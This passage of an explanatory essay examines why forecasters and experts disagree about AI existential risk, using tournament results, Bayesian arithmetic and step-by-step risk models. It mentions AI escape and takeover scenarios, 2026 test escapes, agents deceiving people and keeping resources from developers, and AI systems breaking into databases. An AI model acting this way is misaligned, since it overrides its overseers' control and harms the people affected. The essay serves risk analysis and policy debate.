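People may also be poor judges of how they will react. The concerned group expected new AI policies to change their estimates only modestly, yet within weeks three of them had lowered theirs because of the political response to AI. Another question was about a scenario in which AI had caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median risk estimate for that scenario was 37% after about ten minutes' thought. After about an hour on a more detailed version, it was 17%, which was below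 their starting point.

### Longer horizons and milder outcomes

The third hypothesis was that the groups disagree about the more distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that AI would take longer to acquire physical skills than mental ones, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

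The groups were much closer on a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| Any of the wider set before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
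| Any of the wider set, 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of the wider set, 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

Over the thousand years, the concerned group's median implied a 40% chance of at least one of these outcomes, and the sceptics' median implied 30%. (Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.) The longer horizon accounts for only part of the agreement. For the period before 2100, including milder outcomes reduces the ratio between the groups' estimates from about 170 to less than 5.

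The two groups disagreed most about whether AI would deliberately cause extinction this century. The concerned group put the probability at 12% and the sceptics at about 0.02%. But the sceptics were slightly more worried, at 4% against 2%, about people using AI to oppress others, for example through a global surveillance state that made most lives miserable.

The thousand-year figures are poor evidence about what will happen, because nobody has shown any skill at forecasting the year 3000, but they are better evidence about what the sceptics believe. A sceptic's forecast of 0.12% does not express confidence that AI will turn out well, and several sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should bring the same policy response as a 25% chance. That is correct for a measure that breaks even at 0.12%, as in the earlier example.

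### Which outcome needs explaining?

The remaining hypothesis was that the groups differ in how they see the world in general. The sceptics tended to expect change to be slow and to distrust long theoretical arguments. The concerned group thought past experience was a poor guide to something as new as AI and was more willing to follow an argument through several steps.

A concerned participant under the alias Teshi said that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the things that must go *right* for humanity to survive. If each list has five items with a 50% chance each, the product is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The first approach then gives a 3% chance of extinction, while the second gives a 3% chance of survival and so about a 97% chance of extinction. The results differ because the first approach assumes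 that humanity survives by default and the second assumes that it dies out.

This helps explain why discussing individual steps achieved so little. A sceptic who becomes more worried about one of five steps, or a concerned person who becomes more hopeful about one, still has four others supporting their original view. It also makes the item missing from the sceptics' summary look important, because that item was the concerned group's default.

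Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about whether this amounts to a difference in worldview. One suggested that the concerned group might trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, which would look like special pleading. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. Someone agreed with this but replied that if a complicated argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough. This is a reasonable objection to high confidence in the concerned view. It is weaker against someone who only doubts that the risk is as low as 0.1%, because the superforecasters earned their records on short-run questions and their arguments also failed to persuade the other side.

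### Eleven people on each side

The organisers deliberately chose people from the two ends of the range of opinion, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% does not measure how far apart experts usually are. Someone at 3% might have reacted quite differently to the same discussions. The samples were also very small. When the researchers simulated other groups of eleven by resampling the participants, a few of the top cruxes kept their places, but many other rankings depended heavily on chance.

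No one joined the study as a representative of policy analysts. We can't tell from the study whether an analyst who trusts regulators because she has worked with them would have had better arguments than the sceptics did, or would have changed her mind more readily on learning how AI systems behave. The study also ended in May 2023, when the sceptics were saying that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would affect them more than theory. The incidents of 2026 were roughly that kind of demonstration, so the same people might give different answers today.

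### Facts, predictions or values?

If people disagree about AI risk because they want different things, evidence will not reconcile them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looks for the source of the disagreement in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with scientists and technologists. The study used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and to label each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement.

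They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers. Of 9,182 pairs, 82% had conclusions that one person could not consistently hold. They used the models to find where each pair diverged and to separate the root differences, which do not depend on any other, from those that would disappear once a root was settled. On average, 40.1% of the root differences were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about facts and 11.1% about values. Facts made up nearly 39% of the premises in these arguments, about twice their share of the root differences.

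One pair was the computer scientists Yann LeCun, who considers the danger overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a network of well-behaved AI systems could make failures recoverable. In debates about AI companions, by contrast, guests often disagreed about what counts as a good relationship.

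Koçak and colleagues see their result as agreeing with the adversarial collaboration, which also found little moral conflict. The two studies fit together well, although none of the five labels covers a disagreement about how far to trust theory, which would probably appear as a causal claim or a forecast. Podcast guests are no more typical of policy analysts than superforecasters are, and the study compared views about the risk, not about what governments should do, where values matter more. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that a state justify restrictions on freedom is partly moral, and someone could accept it however high or low they think the risk is.

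### What the rival camps agree on

Some of those who wrote *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* also spent two days at a CSET workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held differences between their views of the near future, and were surprised to find none. That November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in the magazine Asterisk, set out eleven points of agreement.

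Both sides agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds *strong AGI*, meaning systems that can learn, adapt, coordinate and work independently at least as well as the best humans. They also agree that if it arrives within a decade, the results will not be normal at all. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median arrival dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it soon because they think it would have to develop through long contact with the real world. They expect people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

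The two camps make such similar predictions for the next few years that events in those years may do little to decide between them. Both expected AI to pass most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 while still sometimes failing to book a flight. Both also expected that AI would not be making scientific discoveries independently by early 2029. The mathematical results of 2026 already make that last forecast look doubtful, but they don't favour either camp because both made it.

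Their shared policy proposals are more useful to a government that cannot wait. Both camps consider alignment unsolved and want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would keep current systems from running critical infrastructure or nuclear weapons on their own, require independent audits, protect whistleblowers and build technical expertise in government. They agree that rapid improvement of AI in secret could be catastrophic. They still disagree about what would keep strong AGI safe. *AI 2027* expects other controls to fail as machines become increasingly superhuman, which would make alignment essential, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those controls.

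Narayanan and Kapoor warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. They are now working with the *AI 2027* authors to try to develop measurements that would show which of the two futures is approaching.

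## Do past forecasts show who reasons better?

Months of discussion barely changed either side's views, so another way to compare them is to check who has been right before. The forecasts that people can check concern test scores, prices and dates, so anyone who relies on them has to argue that skill at these carries over to forecasts about the end of humanity.

### How scoring works and where it stops

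The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so low scores are good. One question in the 2022 tournament was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems did so in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and specialists 8.6%. If we treat it as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters score

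(1 − 0.023)² = 0.955

and the specialists (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835. Someone who had said 50% would have scored 0.25. If no AI had managed it, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, with the superforecasters slightly ahead.

A forecaster's result on one question is very weak evidence of skill. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong performance relative to others over many questions, which reduces the role of luck, and notes that researchers usually adjust scores for question difficulty. Superforecasters earned their title this way. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that they make up about 1.5% of a self-selected group, and that tournament questions are much tidier than real problems.

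Extinction forecasts provide no comparable track record. They concern one question rather than hundreds, and its answer will come too late to guide any decision. Nobody could score the forecasts after an extinction, so a forecaster who said 0% can only ever receive a perfect score, and that score would not be evidence of good judgement.

Even ordinary long-range forecasts are hard to test. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) aimed only to find a topic on which long-range geopolitical forecasters had a reasonable chance of doing well. It chose national borders and countries' status as nuclear powers, which change rarely and for known reasons. AI has changed quickly, and people still disagree about why. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of which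 kinds of forecaster do best.

### The tournament's first results

The 2022 tournament included some questions of this sort. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which the institute published in September 2025, covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by the middle of that year. These questions were about AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. Both groups had expected slower AI progress than occurred. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

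| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Overall, the specialists were about as accurate as the other group. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

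Specialists expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. The specialists' greater accuracy on AI therefore looks more like the result of a general tendency to expect faster change than of better reasoning.

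Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change will do well on such questions but will never predict a disaster. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, though the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

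The institute also checked whether more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the long run. It divided participants into four groups by their short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so neither sceptics nor people worried about AI can claim that the best forecasters share their view. The test was not very sensitive, because it used only 38 questions. Few of those concerned AI, so it could easily have missed a link between accuracy about AI in particular and worry about it.

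More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. One is about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* made the subject widely known, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

### Who else has been too slow?

Superforecasters also did poorly on AI in an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that they underestimated progress on AI tests by the widest margin of any group. In the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

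LEAP's members made a similar mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five, so the score may exaggerate how far progress outpaced the forecast.

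The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median respondent expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize-type problem in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd himself had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He found that only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. This counts against dismissing their forecasts as marketing, although they could be good at forecasting capabilities and still be poor at forecasting danger.

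Forecasters have underestimated change less consistently in the rest of the world. Predictions on the website Metaculus were too low for test scores but too high for computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on national income or employment by now.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* offers rare evidence of how well people concerned about AI forecast its progress. Three quarters of its 421 forecasters saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to outdo human workers at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The group's median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The group was also very close on a test of machine-learning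 research, too low on two other tests and too high on one.

Epoch AI's group was less accurate about developments outside the laboratory than about AI test results. They expected the leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the real figure. Their good forecasts of AI test results can't be compared directly with the superforecasters' poor ones, because the group was forecasting one year ahead and the superforecasters in the tournament about three. Within the group, people who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

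### Changing one's mind in public

LEAP has begun to record which forecasters revise their views after noticing that a forecast was wrong. In its eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. Panellists used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

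Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. Most people hardly changed their answers, but 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The panel may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

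We can't draw firm conclusions from this about the panel's views on catastrophe. Silver's scale measures how much a technology matters, not whether it does harm, and 57.5% of the experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States to be positive over the next 20 years. LEAP first asked about catastrophe in the following survey, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is a fuller example of someone revising their view. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term". Companies were training models to use web browsers and Excel as separate skills, which he thought made little sense if a machine that learns as people do was close. In early 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

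On 13 November 2026 he announced that he now expected it by 2030. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives reasons that others can examine. Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 of use a day to over $7,000 in one summer. Above all, within two years AI had gone from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems.

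The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI proves theorems but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel accepts this but argues that it matters less in AI research, where companies mostly want methods that work and have needed little new theory. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still held part of his earlier view, that models are less useful in ordinary jobs because they learn poorly.

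Patel's reasons can be challenged, because most of the figures come from companies that sell AI, and money spent on AI is a poor measure of what it achieves. But a reader can see what he believed before, when he changed his mind and why, and can check in 2030 whether he was right. Few policy experts with low estimates of the risk have published anything so easy to check. Even so, his forecast is about what AI will be able to do, so someone could accept all of it without changing their p(doom).

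### Checking a written argument

Policy experts more often publish arguments than forecasts, but an argument can rest on claims that time will test. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), which the US think tank published on 11 July 2025, is a good example. It advised policymakers to concentrate on more urgent harms, partly because existing models could not soon become dangerous. The article made three claims about AI progress:

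- training larger models on more data had "hit a wall";
- language models no longer showed the exponential improvement of 2022 and 2023;
- there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research at the level of an ordinary human technician.

Brookings was at least partly right about the first. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated, with great uncertainty, that no leading company had yet done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Brookings also noted that the newer techniques had helped mainly in science, mathematics, logic and coding, and much of the most striking progress since then has been in those areas.

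The second claim has held up poorly. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad that month. Todd reports that the best FrontierMath score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. The time horizons METR measures were still growing exponentially in late 2026. Larger training runs may have been giving smaller returns, but developers had found other ways to improve their models.

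The third claim was defensible when it appeared. A randomised trial by METR found that programmers working with the AI tools of early 2025 took longer over their tasks. *AI 2027*, which Brookings criticised, described agents that were "great at helping with AI research" by the end of 2025, but its authors later judged that AI was helping a good deal with coding and much less with the rest of research. The claim held for about a year, until Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led more than a quarter of its AI research and development work the month before.

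A Brookings article concluded that there was "still plenty of time" to solve alignment. Nobody can score this forecast because it has no date. But the article accepted that alignment was unsolved and that building superintelligence without progress on it would be "extremely risky", so its reassurance depended on superintelligence being far off. By the article's reasoning, anyone who found the argument convincing in 2025 should be more worried now.

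### A miss on the other side

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, would rise from about 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. The best score by then was 74.5%.

The AI Futures Project published this result itself in February 2026, along with its other misses. Across all the scenario's numerical predictions, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. A different way of averaging would have given 75% or more, but the group chose the less flattering figure. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than predicted.

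The group's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He counts coding as automated once a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Models had improved faster over the winter than the group expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in August.

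A critic could reasonably object that people who predict disaster can always move the date. The best protection against this is a forecast that will soon fail if it is wrong, such as one for 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel (2026) published on 27 November, Kokotajlo said he expects superintelligence in 2027. His opponent, Ege Erdil, expects full automation around 2040. For 2027, Erdil expects only AI that can beat any video game on a large online store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

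### How far should a miss move an estimate?

*Bayes' rule* gives the size of the revision. Convert the probability to odds, multiply by how many times likelier the evidence is if the concerned view is right than if it is wrong, and convert back. Take the sceptics' median of 0.12% from the 2023 adversarial collaboration and some evidence that is five times likelier under the concerned view:

(0.0012 / 0.9988) × 5 = 0.006, or a probability of about 0.6%.

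The estimate is five times as high but still well below 1%. To reach 10%, this sceptic would need evidence about 92 times as likely under the concerned view as under the sceptical one.

Several forecasting misses can together justify a large change in a probability, but only if they are separate pieces of evidence. On the tournament's four AI questions, the specialists gave the actual results between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the specialists are a very rough stand-in for the concerned view, multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of about 65, which would raise a probability of 0.12% to about 7%. But all four results reflect the same fact, that AI improved faster than expected, and multiplying the ratios counts it four times. Counting it once, at the ratio of 2.5 between the two groups' averages, raises 0.12% to only 0.3%.

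Test scores alone could hardly justify a much larger change. According to the median forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from LEAP's experts, even going from certainty of slow progress to certainty of rapid progress would make the risk by 2100 only five times as high.

The same arithmetic limits how much *AI 2027*'s miss counts against the concerned view. If the slow progress of 2025 was twice as likely if that view is wrong as if it is right, a 20% estimate that it is right falls to 11%. Even a ratio of two may be too high, because slower progress mostly delays the danger that concerned people expect.

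### Views that do not depend on slow progress

For some people with low estimates, the right likelihood ratio is close to one, so their estimate should stay about the same. Ball expects machines more intelligent than people within a decade and thinks they would still fail to take over. AI's success at famous mathematical problems is the sort of progress he predicted, so it gives him no reason to change his mind. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is more open to challenge, because their case for safety relies on people keeping control as AI spreads slowly. They can point to the lack of any large effect on national income, but the surprising growth in AI companies' revenue counts somewhat against them.

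The evidence that should shift Ball's view concerns what AI can do in the world: whether agents can get money and computers, deceive people and stay out of reach. The test escapes of 2026 bear directly on this, as does a result in Epoch AI's survey. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did so. Many had doubted that models could give real help to people without expert training. That miss is more relevant to mass death than any mathematics score, though it concerns misuse, which already worried Ball.

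Fast AI progress would not count against Ball's main claim, so slow progress does not support it either, and past forecasts provide almost no evidence for or against it. Ball, or an adviser who agrees with him, could change that by forecasting, for example, whether by the end of 2028 any AI agent will have kept money and computers out of its developer's control for a month.

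## How can one person's estimate be checked step by step?

Ball says a takeover would require many steps, but he gives no probability for any of them. If someone assigns a probability to each step, other people can check the resulting estimate.

### Six steps

If a catastrophe requires A, then B, then C, its probability is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The best-known list of this kind for AI comes from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He estimated how likely each of these steps was by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

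1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan strategically.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth using.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage.
5. Their power grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control.
6. This loss of control is an existential catastrophe.

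Carlsmith's total was about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%.

Suppose one adviser gives each of six steps a 40% chance and another gives each step 70%. Multiplying the steps together gives the first adviser an overall risk of about 0.4% (0.4⁶) and the second about 12% (0.7⁶). A moderate disagreement at every step is enough to make one adviser judge the risk low and the other find it concerning.

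The last step has to be clearly defined, or people who multiply the probabilities will end up estimating the likelihood of different events. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, instead breaks risk down into a hazard, the value exposed to it and how vulnerable that value is. He complains that "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard, and asks what outcomes could be *similarly* bad to extinction.

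### Why a long list can give too low a total

The adviser who says 40% six times may be treating the steps as independent. Imagine that she is unsure whether developers are careless and alignment is hard. If so, every step has a 70% chance. If not, every step has a 10% chance. She thinks the two cases equally likely, so each step considered alone has a 40% chance. But the chance of all six is

0.5 × 0.7⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 5.9%,

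about fourteen times her 0.4%. Her mistake is to go on answering 40% after supposing that the earlier steps have happened. If the first step happens, she should suspect that she is in the dangerous case, and the chance of the second rises to 62.5%.

A chain of steps also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's steps end with misaligned AI taking power, so they leave out a terrorist who uses an obedient AI to make a virus. They also leave out the possibility that somebody builds another dangerous system after people contain the first. If ten such systems each independently had a 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 4%.

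People may also lower their numbers because the list is long and 95% feels overconfident. If the right probabilities are 95% for each of five steps and 40% for a sixth, the total is 31%. Lowering the five to 70% cuts it to 7%. Splitting a step in two can also make the total too low. The two halves of a 40% step should still multiply to 40%, which means about 63% each if they are equally likely, so someone who gives each half 50% cuts the total by more than a third.

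### Stories that hide their steps

A vivid story can have the opposite effect, because each added detail makes it easier to imagine but less likely to be true. The machine-learning researchers who gave a higher probability to extinction through loss of control than to extinction by AI in general may have made this mistake. A story in which an AI escapes, makes money by fraud, hires a laboratory and releases a virus can feel like one event, but if each of those four steps has a 50% chance, the whole story has only about a 6% chance. Catastrophe could still be likely, because this story is only one route to it.

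Reassuring stories also have unstated steps. "We would just switch it off" assumes that people notice the danger in time, agree to act and reach every copy of the AI.

### A map of the doom debate

In May 2026 a team of nine at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, published a website on which people can build and compare estimates. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, explains how it works. The user picks a danger, such as existential catastrophe, and a period, such as 30 years. The map then divides the future with four questions:

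- Does AI make the danger more likely?
- If so, does most of the danger come from one dominant AI or from several?
- If from one, does it understand what would cause such a catastrophe?
- If it does, does it expect its own actions to cause one?

At each fork the user enters the chance of each branch and the chance of catastrophe within it. Suppose someone thinks that AI makes the danger worse with 80% probability. In that case she considers one dominant AI and several AIs equally likely, with a 20% chance of catastrophe from one and 10% from several. If AI does not make the danger worse, she puts the chance at 1%. Her total is

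0.8 × (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10%) + 0.2 × 1% = 12.2%.

The *sensitivity analysis* calculates how much the total changes when she changes one number. Raising the 10% for several AIs to 15% adds two percentage points, while raising her 80% to 85% adds only 0.7, so she would do better to think harder about the 10%. Users who are unsure of a number can enter a range, and the site simulates how this affects the total.

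To compare two people's estimates, the site puts one person's number into the other's tree. In Herrington's example, if A accepts B's figure of 15% for several AIs, A's total moves 2.2 points towards B's. Accepting one of B's numbers can also move A's total further from B's, if A is more pessimistic about everything else. Two advisers can use this comparison to find where they disagree, but not what would settle the disagreement, because, unlike the crux scores in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, it involves no future event that anyone could observe.

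The second part of *We made a map of the doom debate* explains that the branches at each fork must cover every possibility without overlapping, which should keep users from forgetting a route. The first fork is less clear-cut than this suggests, because it concerns AI's overall effect. A future in which AI prevents more catastrophes than it causes belongs on the branch where AI does not make the danger worse, even though AI might still cause a catastrophe.

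Readers objected that the map leaves out how fast AI will improve, whether current alignment methods will keep working and whether governments will take the danger seriously. The last omission matters most for policy experts. Someone who trusts institutions, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, can enter a low number at the end of a branch but has nowhere to record why. An earlier tree from the same project included a node for human policy. *Are we locked into p(doom)*, by one of the participants, says that node was arguably already so certain that giving it a probability meant little. Herrington accepts that a structure meant for everyone will contain parts that some people find meaningless.

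The site also offers ready-made worldviews of prominent figures. An AI produced these from public statements and the people have not endorsed them, so they are a poor guide to anyone's real cruxes.

### Do many uncertain steps make a safe world more likely?

The health economist Alex Bates used Carlsmith's steps to argue for optimism in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk to assume that someone builds AGI and to estimate the probability of each step. Their typical answers ranged from 57% to 97% and multiplied to 18.7%. When he asked for the overall probability directly, the typical answer was 23.2%, so their estimates for the steps may have been slightly low.

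Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers and repeat this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and around 5% of them were 50% or more. Many results were low because a single very low answer keeps the product low, even when the other answers are high. For example, four steps at 60%, one at 10% and one at 100% multiply to about 1.3%. Bates concluded that the risk from out-of-control AI is probably below 3%.

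Bates took the method from a 2018 paper on why we see no aliens. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contained ten billion alien civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but finding none would be unsurprising. Bates summarised his own results as 1.6%, using the geometric mean of the odds, a kind of average that gives very small values more influence.

Readers of *Dissolving AI Risk* replied that this is the wrong average for making decisions, and that policy should rest on the ordinary average, which was 9.7% for Bates's simulated results. One reader noticed that those results included a 7.6% chance of a risk above 35%. That alone adds at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability, so the total can't be 1.6%.

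Bates defended his approach by comparing it to assessing the fire risk of a house. Suppose homes in a neighbourhood have an average 10% chance of catching fire each year, but only because one bad electrician wired some of them. The houses he wired have a 50% chance and the rest have 1%. An owner should find out who wired her house, because a dangerous house needs rewiring at once, while a safe one needs few precautions. This is a good argument for more research into which kind of world we live in, which Bates recommended. But until the owner finds out, she should buy insurance for a 10% risk, and governments are in the same position.

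It is also doubtful that the simulated results represent possible worlds. One reader imagined two people, one certain that a coin toss will decide whether we survive, the other unsure whether alignment is easy or almost hopeless. Both would answer 50%, so their survey answers wouldn't show the difference. Mixing different people's answers also works only if the steps are independent, as Bates admits. Another reader multiplied six random numbers between 10% and 90%, which gives about 1.6% on average, so a six-step chain can produce Bates's headline figure even when the answers are random. When Bates dropped outlying answers at a reader's suggestion, the figure rose to about 7%.

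### An estimate that rose fivefold

Many people change their estimates without showing how. A reader of *My AI vibes are shifting* could not see why the considerations listed there should lower p(doom) from 5% to 1%. The newsletter writer Liam Robins (2025) showed much more of his reasoning in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*. He started from eleven claims that the debate host Liron Shapira had used in a live debate with him, any one of which might save humanity if true. In June 2025 he gave probabilities for most of them, and he revised these in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026).

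| Reassuring claim | 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI by 2040 | 15% | 5% |
| AI cannot go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI will not be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| People will detect and stop a misaligned AGI | 20% | 30% |
| AI will not try to conquer the universe | 50%, later given as 25% | 25% |
| People can align a superintelligence | 20% | 20% |
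| An aligned superintelligence will bring peace | 80% | 80% |
| A misaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% |

His totals fit a simple calculation. On the 2026 figures, there is a 93% chance that a physically dangerous superintelligence arrives. It turns out harmful if none of three claims saves us (moral goodness, no wish for conquest, successful alignment), which has a probability of 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 51%. People then fail to stop it and it does not spare them 69% of the time. In the other 49% of cases there is still a 20% chance that things go badly. This gives

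0.93 × (0.51 × 0.69 + 0.49 × 0.2) = 42%.

The same calculation explains why Robins's earlier estimate appears as both 2.76% and 3.38%. The 2025 article gave a 50% chance that AI will not try to conquer the universe, which makes the total 30.6%. The 2026 article lists that chance as 25%, "same as before", which makes the old total 37.5%. Robins then multiplied the total by 0.75 because past prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were not worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials did not seem worried either. Together these discounts come to 0.09, which reduces 30.6% to 2.76% and 37.5% to 3.38%. He presumably changed the 50% to 25% after first publishing the estimate.

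The discounts themselves were faulty. Robins called them Bayes factors, but he multiplied probabilities by them, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies odds. When the calculation is done correctly, 37.5% becomes 5.1%. One reader also pointed out that his method could never give an answer above 9%, even if all the reassuring claims were certainly false.

In 2026, after a year of progress in AI agents and mathematics, Robins became surer that AGI will arrive by 2040. He also became more doubtful that intelligence brings moral goodness, partly because AI systems had done things that they admitted were wrong, such as breaking into other organisations' databases. On its own, each of these changes raises his total by about four points. But he became more hopeful that people could stop a misaligned AGI, because the year's incidents were not catastrophic and had drawn attention from companies and governments.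 That change lowers the total by about three and a half points.

Overall, the evidence moved him only from 37.5% to 42.2%. With the old discounts, his final estimate would have risen from 3.38% to 3.8%. It rose to 17.42% because he dropped two of the discounts and replaced the third with a weighted average. He gives superforecasters, whose median he puts at 0.88% by 2050, a weight of 60%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

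Robins admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged logarithmically instead. Doing so with the same weights gives about 4.9%, so the choice of average affects his estimate far more than anything he learned during the year.

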